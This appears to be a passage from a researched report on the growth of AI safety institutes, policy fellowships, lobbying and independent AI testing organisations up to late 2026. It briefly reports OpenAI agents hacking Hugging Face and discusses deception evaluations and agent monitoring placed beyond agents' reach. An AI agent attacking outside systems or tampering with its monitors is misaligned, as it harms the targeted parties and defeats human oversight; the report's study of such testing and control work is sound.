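The staff figures for 2024 and 2026 come from the AI Security Institute, as the body is now called. The last funding figure is calculated from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which put the American centre's $10 million a year at about one-eighth of the British budget. Technical staff roughly tripled in two years, growing by about 80% a year, compared with 26% a year in McAleese's census of technical staff at dedicated organisations. Both staff figures are minimums, so the true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. They exclude the institute's policy, operations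 and strategy teams.

The AI Security Institute has new funding and new jobs, but many of its senior staff already worked in the field. According to the institute, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute therefore fits the prediction that governments would bring their own budgets better than the prediction that they would bring their own experts. Some of its growth must also have come from hiring people away from companies and universities that already worked on safety.

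The institute also funds outside research. Its Challenge Fund, launched in 2025, supports work on misuse, human oversight and alignment. Hogarth, quoted in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told Greenberg of the news site Digit that alignment research was not keeping pace with AI development. In February 2026 the project announced its first 60 grants, and new partners brought its total funding to £27 million. The average grant is therefore at most £450,000, enough to pay a small university team for a year or two.

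An August 2026 job notice from the AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), called the institute the world's largest and best-funded team devoted to understanding advanced AI risks. Its budget far exceeds that of its American counterpart. The claim about size holds only if the European AI Office is excluded, since that office has more staff but also many duties unrelated to such risks.

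### The American centre

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. According to EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*, the first director was appointed in February 2024 and the first $10 million came in March. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before release.

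In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre's budget has barely changed. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, of which "up to" $10 million, or about 0.5%, was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a newsletter on government spending. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's total for the year at about $15 million by including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

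IFP also estimated what the centre would need to do the jobs the White House has given it. Counting staff, computing and programme costs, it estimated that a minimal version, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. The centre has a little over half of that, or less than two-fifths without the loan.

Politicians of both parties have shown interest in giving the centre more money. By late July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte had offered an amendment to raise its budget to $100 million to cover the extra work expected of it. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to FedScoop, which covers government technology. He also said that OpenAI's disclosure that month of how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face showed how urgent the centre's mission was. The administration has requested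 much less for 2027. Budget slides from NIST (2026) show an extra $17 million for AI across the whole agency. If all of it went to the centre, the centre's budget would reach $27 million, just above IFP's minimum.

There seems to be no official figure for the centre's staff. McAleese, an outsider, guessed in his September 2025 census that it had 10 full-time equivalents. Three months later the centre was looking for recruits, guest researchers and non-profit partners to carry out 17 tasks under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

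The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that the government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that NIST's head, Arvind Raman, would fill in, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

### The White House moves in

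On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a scheme under which developers could let the government examine a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, will use a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the scheme, but it had published neither the document nor the measures it would use, Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

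NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the name the centre took in the autumn, still describes it as industry's main contact in the government for testing commercial systems. But control of the centre has been shifting. Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help run it, and in October the administration was planning to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relied on a report in The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had asked centre staff to report to it informally.

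Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. By the end of 2026 the budget showed little sign of more money, though Congress had not finished the 2027 spending bills.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force advises the president, and its published remit does not include testing models. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches among the task force's subjects. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists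 three vice chairs, from the Defense Department, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission, but none from the Commerce Department, which houses the centre.

In December the task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord on AI. Besides hiring outside auditors, the companies agreed to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies choose and pay these auditors and committee members themselves.

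### The European AI Office

The European Commission opened its AI Office in 2024. Unlike the British and American bodies, it can enforce a law, the AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

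On 2 August 2026 the Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test models itself, and require a developer to fix or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of December 2026, it is too early to say how strictly the Office will use its powers.

In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff. McAleese's count includes only 50 of them, because many work on other matters, such as promoting AI in European industry. The Office is still the strongest example of a government doing what Schubert's conditions suggested would come late, because it can impose the same restraint on rival companies simultaneously. It covers only models sold in the European Union.

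### Other countries and the network

| Body | Founded or announced | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | November 2023 | over 100 technical (June 2026) | about $80 million a year (November 2026) |
| United States | November 2023 | about 10 FTE (McAleese, September 2025) | $10 million, plus about $5 million of a loan (2026 financial year) |
| Japan | February 2024 | | |
| European Union | 2024 | over 125, all duties (2025) | |
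| Singapore | May 2024 | | |
| South Korea | November 2024 | about 30 planned (2024) | |
| Canada | November 2024 | | C$50 million over five years (2024) |
| India | January 2025 | | |
| China | February 2025 | | |

Several of the smaller bodies are partly existing work under a new name. Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India planned a hub linked to universities and other institutions, and China's body connects existing institutes and represents them abroad. Counting each as a new institution overstates how much governments have added, so funding and staff are better measures than the number of institutes.

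In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of AI safety institutes at a meeting in San Francisco. India and China were not among the members. The members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content and agreed on shared principles for assessing risk. They have since run joint tests, in which several institutes examine the same model and compare results. The first test showed that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could noticeably change a model's score. Later tests covered models working in different languages and AI agents that use software tools.

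This is useful groundwork, because two governments cannot agree on whether a model is dangerous if their tests give different results for technical reasons. But it is a long way from agreeing on what to do about a dangerous model, and the network has no power to require anything. In December 2025 the members took "safety" out of its name too, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

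### Influence on companies

Budgets and staff positions are the most reliable part of the official record, but companies' decisions are harder to trace to an institute's work. The best evidence of an institute's influence comes from the companies themselves. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in one of its agents, and that it had fixed them within one business day. It also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports about weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

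These cases show that a company will accept help with a fault that is easy to fix. Delaying or cancelling a release is a much bigger sacrifice, and there seems to be no public case of a company doing so because an institute asked. Companies might have done so privately, but a company that publicises fixes has little reason to hide a cautious decision. The longer time that British experts needed to defeat a model's refusals might reflect the institute's advice, but it might equally reflect the companies' own wish to avoid a scandal.

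### Whether the new names changed the work

The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. People who define AI safety broadly can fairly call this a change in the work, but the institute dropped nothing that falls under the narrow definition, since it had tested for weapons and hacking from the start. Its main programmes for outside research on alignment, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project, both came after the renaming. The institute also took on work closer to ordinary security, including a partnership with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs in February 2026, but there is no sign that this displaced work on catastrophic risks.

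The American case is harder to judge. When the Commerce Department announced CAISI, it complained of "censorship and regulations" pursued "under the guise of national security", in the words that ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's five areas of focus:

- spreading AI through the American economy
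- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

Little on that list addresses the risk of losing control of AI, and the centre's work has matched the list fairly well. According to NIST, the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and has agreed to help the government's purchasing agency test AI before buying it.

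Other evidence suggests continuity. The flaws that OpenAI fixed were found through the same kind of testing the institute did under its old name. In October 2026 the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA published NIST's ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test advanced agents. Lau and colleagues reported that the agencies urged developers to limit what agents can reach and to put monitoring systems where the agents cannot tamper with them. Researchers who work on AI control, one of the rarest subjects at the conferences, give much the same advice.

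The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why. The October practices are guidance for developers, so they do not replace the missing test results. The name change probably did not cause this, because the centre was still publishing evaluations in April 2026, ten months after it dropped "safety" from its name. White House officials had begun helping to run the centre at about that time, which suggests they may have been involved but does not establish who made the decision.

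The centre's third name describes its work even less clearly. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. For now the order gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) pointed out that researchers have long used "superintelligence" for AI that outperforms people at every task. A reader could therefore take CAISSI for a body that studies such systems. Anyone who searched official names for "AI safety" would conclude that Britain and the United States had left the field, although the British institute has more staff than under its old name.

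## Policy staff in think tanks and legislatures

Government AI institutes test models and publish guidance, but legislators pass the laws. Few legislators are experts on AI, so they rely on their staff, think tanks and lobbyists. If early AI safety workers were right about a surge, more people in these jobs should now be working on AI, some of them on its worst risks.

Nobody seems to keep a register of AI policy jobs. McAleese's census comes closest, with 489 non-technical FTE in 2025, but part of the increase since 2022 comes from organisations he missed that year. Fellowship classes, annual reports, bills and lobbying disclosures each cover part of the workforce. They overlap, because someone who finishes a research fellowship and joins a Senate office appears in two records.

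### Fellowships

Many technical specialists enter AI policy in Washington through fellowships that pay them to work in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank for a year or two. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* explained in October 2023 that a 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government. The office then does not have to pay the expert's salary itself.

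The Horizon Fellowship, which concentrates on AI and biotechnology, began in 2022 as the Technology Policy Fellowship, run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Its first class had 15 people, ten for AI and five for biosecurity. Ten of the 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. They started that summer, months before ChatGPT appeared, so the programme was preparing for political interest in AI before there was much of it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that grew out of the programme, now runs it.

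TechCongress, which has placed technologists with members and committees of Congress since 2015, is a useful comparison because it covers technology in general. The table also includes the three-month research fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which trains people for policy work but does not place them in government.

| Year | Horizon | TechCongress | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
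| 2019 | | 8 | |
| 2022 | 15 | | |
| 2024 | | | 36 |
| 2025 | 27 | 14 | 81 |
| 2026 | 35 | 16 | about 100 planned |

Horizon's figure for 2025 comes from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026), an automated summary of Horizon's own pages. The figure for 2026 comes from a job notice, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). The notice also gives a total of more than 80 fellows before the 2026 class, which leaves about 20 a year for 2023 and 2024. So Horizon's classes grew slowly just after ChatGPT's release and faster from 2025. Over the four years, growth averaged

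(35/15)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 24% a year

which is close to the 26% in McAleese's count of technical staff.

TechCongress grew more slowly. It had eight fellows in 2019, its largest class to that date according to FedScoop, and welcomed 16 in January 2026 (TechCongress, 2026), which is growth of about 10% a year. It had hoped for 20 fellows in 2026 (TechCongress, 2025). TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) lists 15 placements.

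These numbers are small. Horizon's class of 2026 has only 20 more fellows than its class of 2022. By July 2026 the programme had more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which relayed the latest call for applicants to students. Horizon says its own lack of staff is the main obstacle to further growth. In 2025 it added a part-time remote programme for people trying to move into AI policy, with mentoring and grants of up to $100,000. More than 60 people took part in two trial rounds, and Horizon plans to take 100 to 150 or more a year.

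Many fellows stay in government or policy work. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. Horizon says that a large majority of its alumni remain in policy and public service. Founders Pledge's donor recommendation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that when Horizon had placed a little over 50 people, everyone who had finished the fellowship was still working in those areas. We expect the proportion who stay to fall as the early classes get older.

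However, "policy and public service" is a broad category that would include a fellow who left AI for energy policy. One of the five TechCongress fellows who took permanent posts in 2025 now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres, among other subjects. The 2026 class covers cybersecurity, privacy and energy as well as AI. Counting all these fellows as AI policy staff would be generous, and it would be wrong to treat them as AI safety staff.

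No British or European fellowship seems to have as long a public record. Secondment is the nearest equivalent, and in 2025 GovAI lent more of its staff than before to outside bodies, including Britain's technology department and the OECD.

### GovAI

GovAI, one of the oldest organisations devoted to AI governance, began about ten years ago and moved its main office from Oxford to London in April 2025. Ord, whose 2014 essay advised early workers to build up people and influence before doing specific research, sits on its board. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how one such organisation grew in a year.

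| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at the end of the year | about 30 | 40 |
| Research team | 11 | 17 |
| Spending | about $6 million | $11.9 million |
| Three-month fellows | 36 | 81 |
| Applications | 9,700 | 18,000 |

The 2024 figures for spending and fellows come from the growth rates GovAI gives for 2025. Its director counts 74 fellows for 2025 instead of 81, but the number roughly doubled by either count.

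GovAI's staff grew by a third while its spending nearly doubled. The spending figure exaggerates its growth because it includes the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. The staff figure includes people on one-year visiting posts, so the size of the research team is the best measure. With 17 researchers, GovAI would have been by far the largest governance organisation on McAleese's 2022 list.

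Applicants multiplied much faster than jobs. GovAI received 18,000 applications, about 220 for each fellowship place, compared with 18 per place at MATS. Some of GovAI's applicants may have applied to many programmes at once, so the total does not mean that 18,000 people are committed to a career in AI governance. But the shortage of places resembles the one in technical safety research.

About 60% of GovAI's alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. If that holds for the 81 fellows of 2025, about 49 of them will have such jobs, equal to a tenth of the non-technical staff in McAleese's census. Some will appear in other records, since recent alumni have gone to Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the US Senate and Britain's AI Security Institute.

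GovAI's list of publications for 2025 allows a rough estimate of how much of its work concerns catastrophic risk. Judging by their titles and summaries, nine of the 28 papers clearly do:

- Three are about AI and biological or chemical weapons.
- Three are about the danger thresholds that companies or regulators set for AI models, and whether companies keep to their own safety rules.
- Two are editions of the *International AI Safety Report*, to which GovAI staff contributed.
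- One is about the risks of many advanced AI systems interacting.

Another five are about regulating AI developers and could serve several purposes. The remaining 14 cover subjects like how AI agents should identify themselves online, where companies build data centres, and what the public thinks of AI. So between a third and a half of GovAI's papers concern catastrophic risk, depending on whether we count those five.

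The nine papers address very different questions. In one, Luca Righetti estimated how much AI could increase the risk of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack, he found that the yearly chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 divided by 0.85%). Experts who reviewed the report reached similar median estimates but were very uncertain. Another GovAI paper compared the cost of a data centre in the United States with one in the United Arab Emirates, and found them about equal.

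GovAI says it chose subjects such as data centres and jobs partly to inform American officials, to whom these matter. An organisation that wants to be heard in Washington has a reason to study what politicians already care about. If even GovAI devotes at least half of its output to subjects other than safety, the share on safety at general think tanks is probably lower.

### General think tanks

RAND, a large American think tank that covers many policy areas, expanded its work on AI risk soon after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study potential risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity, according to Politico. Also in April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, was circulating a plan to require developers of advanced AI to get licences. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties,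 and stressed that it was not a RAND report. In September he testified about existential risk to a Senate subcommittee.

RAND is a mainstream institution, but dedicated funders paid for much of its work on AI risk. That work therefore supports the prediction that established institutions would take an interest in the subject, but it is weak evidence that they would pay for the research themselves.

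Other think tanks already had people working on AI when ChatGPT appeared. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which produced the worldwide paper counts, received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before it opened in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. The Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace each hosted two of the fellows who started in summer 2022. Counting all these think tanks' current AI staff as a response to ChatGPT would therefore overstate the surge. General think tanks also don't seem to publish yearly figures for their AI staff, so the size of any later growth is hard to judge.

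### Staff and bills in Congress

Congress has mostly assigned AI work to staff it already employed. In July 2023, Axios (2023) profiled Republican staff working on AI legislation. Senator Todd Young's two staffers had both worked for him before, and his office had recently helped pass a large subsidy programme for chip makers. A count of job titles would probably show no change in an office like his, although its staff now spent many more hours on AI.

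Some specialist structures have appeared since then, including an AI task force that House Democrats had in place by June 2026. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen congressional aides, including those who worked on AI for the task force's co-chairs, to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists. There seems to be no official count of AI staff in Congress or in the British or European parliaments.

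The number of AI bills can show how interested legislators are, but it is weak evidence of how many staff work on AI, because one aide can draft several bills and a member can introduce a bill that nobody expects to pass. It is also hard to decide which bills to count. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips. Most searches for AI bills would include it because of its name, but its subject is trade in hardware. Senators later added it to their version of the annual defence bill. If its text became law that way, a count of AI bills passed could still record the original as a failure.

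Interest in AI regulation has led to few results in Congress. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, but by early 2026 Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way, according to *Generative Influence* (2026), a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. State legislatures have gone further, as California's law on frontier AI shows. The companies that met the aides in Austin were lobbying Congress to override state rules, which suggests they expect those rules to burden them.

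### Lobbying

Lobbying records show the sharpest change after ChatGPT. Public Citizen searched five years of lobbying data for words related to AI and reported in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* (2024) that AI lobbying stayed at a similar level for four years, then rose steeply in 2023. Public Citizen attributed the rise partly to the White House's executive order on AI, but the order came at the end of October 2023, so it can explain little of what happened earlier in the year.

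Only 16% of the clients in Public Citizen's data were technology companies. This fits the prediction that newcomers would take an interest in AI once it became prominent, but their interest may not have been in safety. A hospital chain that lobbies about insurance payments and adds a line about AI in medical billing counts as one client, just as OpenAI does. Keyword searches therefore overstate how many organisations work seriously on AI policy, and they cannot show how many want stricter rules. A breakdown into companies, unions and safety groups would help, but Public Citizen separates only technology companies from everyone else.

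Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. These totals cover lobbying on every subject, although Transformer expects much of Meta's and Google's money to go towards influencing AI policy. Meta spent more than twice GovAI's entire budget. Companies also brief congressional staff, and their briefings matter more when an office has no expert of its own to check them.

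### The dispute over funded fellows

The shortage of experts in Congress was already central to a dispute about who paid for them. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, mostly through Horizon. The three senators leading AI work for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI.

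Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that attention to the risk of human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also thought licensing would protect the biggest companies, because few others could meet the requirements. David Skaggs, a former congressman, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

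Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that it had no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. He said its grant to OpenAI had supported safety research and bought no shares. Moskovitz pledged to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Levine also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden the large companies most. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme did not pursue particular policies or select people for their beliefs about long-term risk. He would have preferred permanent government experts, partly so they could withstand corporate lobbyists, and hoped fellowships would one day be unnecessary.

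Both sides agreed that Congress lacked expertise. Fewer than 1% of people who earn a doctorate in AI go into government, according to Founders Pledge, which also quotes Senator Ted Cruz's remark that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI. But this shortage does not answer the charge, because a fellow's opinions carry more weight in an office with no other expert, and any bias in how the programme chose that fellow matters more too. The dispute therefore depends on whether the fellows share their funder's views and act on them.

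Some evidence supports the critics. In a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. At least two Horizon fellows attended a closed Senate meeting on AI in September 2023, and Open Philanthropy expected fellows to help draft legislation. But in the same document, it said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect a particular worldview. One fellow in the first class worked on fairness in government technology. Another had been an organiser for Data for Black Lives, which in 2023 helped hold a rival briefing for Congress on AI and civil rights. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported that fellows had worked on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa.

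Open Philanthropy had published the names and placements of the first class, and Horizon named its fellows on its website, so Fortune (2023) went too far when it summarised the story in its AI newsletter and said that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. Skaggs made the better point that people who dealt with a fellow might not know about the funder behind Horizon.

Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia also helped fund six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in Senate offices. The five companies provided about 35% of the programme's money, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Stretton's objection applies more directly here, because the companies would have to obey the laws that the fellows might help to write.

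A critic quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* called the money for AI policy fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided" in favour of groups linked to effective altruism. That may have been true of fellowships, but it is much less true of political influence as a whole. Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, whereas Meta and Google together spent $42.5 million on lobbying in 2025.

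The complaint returned in late 2025, this time over limits on chip sales to China. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* connected Horizon to these limits, which many effective altruists support. Two Horizon fellows had worked on such limits, and Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not say whether the fellow had helped with the bill. The connection is weak evidence of influence, because many people who care about military competition with China want the same limits. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so the programme does not obviously favour one party.

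The licensing law that critics feared in 2023 had not passed by early 2026. The fellows may still have affected which risks senators discussed, or how they worded bills that failed. A fair test would compare the bills and hearings of offices that hosted a fellow with those of similar offices that wanted one but did not get one.

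## Independent organisations that test AI models

The United States has no licensing law for advanced AI, so developers can release a model without anyone's approval, but some voluntarily let outside organisations test their models. In 2022, only one small project specialised in this testing. By December 2026, six organisations were working inside OpenAI or Anthropic or had agreed to review the companies' safety work, and Illinois had made yearly outside audits a legal requirement.

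### How an evaluation works

Third-party evaluation, meaning testing by an organisation other than the developer, usually has five steps:

1. The developer gives the testers access to a model. For its o3 model, OpenAI provided early versions as well as the final candidates for launch, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025).
2. The two sides agree on what to test, such as whether the model can break into computer systems.
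3. The testers run the tests. In a hacking test, they might put the model on a simulated network and record how far it gets.
4. The testers write up the results and show the developer a draft.
5. The developer asks them to remove confidential information. The testers then publish a report, or the developer summarises the results in its own safety documents.

The developer can limit the work at almost every step. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to assess the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive or manipulate people. For six weeks from early December 2026, its staff are to work at OpenAI with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training runs. OpenAI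 approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant any further access. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay for the work.

Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and it cannot publish any results about internal models, which could hide the most important findings. Apollo Research, another tester, argued in September 2026 that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings, including any that are withheld from the public.

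Testing a model is only part of auditing its developer. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Miles Brundage defines a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. For example, an auditor might check whether a company restricts access to its model files as it claims, which nobody could learn by questioning the model.

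### How the organisations grew

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was a small organisation that worked on alignment theory. In 2022 it hired Beth Barnes and started ARC Evals to explore independent testing of the most advanced models, according to the posts collected in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would become a separate non-profit, and it renamed itself METR two months later. So in 2022 there was one specialist project and no independent organisation.

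| Organisation | Started | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, inside ARC; separate since 2023 | 27 technical and 6 operations, plus leaders and policy staff (November 2026) | Donations and a small contract with the European AI Office |
| Apollo Research | Mid-2023 | | Grants at first; a company since January 2026 |
| Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs | 2023 | | $80 million from investors (2025) |
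| AVERI | 2025 | 14 planned | $7.5 million raised by January 2026 |

METR has expanded from measuring what AI agents can do to also studying whether they might act against people's intentions, and whether anyone would notice and stop them. Some of its staff already worked on AI safety elsewhere, including Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Ryan Greenblatt at Redwood Research, so METR's growth has partly come from drawing people away from other organisations in the field.

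Apollo Research's chief executive is Marius Hobbhahn, whose 2022 Metaculus essay examined forecasts of safety papers. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records an early grant to the organisation. Apollo was 18 months old in December 2024 (Apollo Research, *Apollo 18-Month Update*, 2024). Apollo Research (2026) said it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, partly because demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly. It also set up a team to sell software that monitors AI agents.

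AVERI is a think tank that Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, co-founded to make outside audits effective and universal, though it does not sell audits itself. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI launched in January 2026, at the same time as a paper by Brundage and more than 30 other researchers. The paper proposed four levels of assurance that an audit could provide. AllMind's summary of the Fortune story, published under the same title, reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to employ its 14 staff for two years, or about $460,000 per person per year including all other costs. The AI Evaluator Forum, which also sets standards, has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for evaluations that Transluce will use to describe its work at OpenAI.

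The six organisations with agreements with OpenAI or Anthropic are METR, Apollo, Transluce, Goodfire, SecureBio and Faculty. Faculty, a British AI company now owned by the consulting firm Accenture, was in business for years before ChatGPT. The increase from one project to six organisations therefore overstates the number of new institutions, but it does show that more organisations have taken up the work.

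### Why testing attracted so much effort

In McAleese's 2025 census, organisations that specialise in testing had many more technical staff than those that specialise in theory. One reason is that testers can start without knowing how to make AI safe. They can test whether a model can steal a password by putting one on a computer and having the model try. A theorist trying to prove that a future system will never try to steal passwords may work for years without knowing if the approach is right.

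Tests also produce results quickly. An Apollo Research job notice offered engineers the chance to run evaluations every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. Funders and new recruits can see within months whether the work succeeds.

Governments and companies also want the results. METR has a contract to help the European AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI, and Britain's AI Security Institute is one of METR's donors. The Decoder reported that large customers and insurers might push developers towards audits even if no law requires them. One of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI, so it would benefit directly from better measures of risk.

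No well-known prediction of a surge seems to have foreseen the rise of independent testing organisations. Ord, Shah and Leech did not single out outside testing. The critics of 2023 came closest, because they expected hazard analysis to attract money and some auditing resembles it, but they did not predict separate organisations working inside the developers.

In testing, too, dedicated organisations such as METR and Apollo came before mainstream institutions. Companies like Accenture followed once developers had a reason to hire them. Few conference papers evaluate dangerous abilities, which suggests that academics have been slower to join, perhaps partly because few of them can get access to unreleased models.

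### Audit laws

In July 2026 Illinois became the third state to pass a law on the most advanced AI models, after California and New York. According to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, Senate Bill 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It requires them to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under it.

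As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Both had to pass by the end of August 2026, when the legislative session closed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) summarises the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. This suggests that neither bill became law, though a short summary could have left them out.

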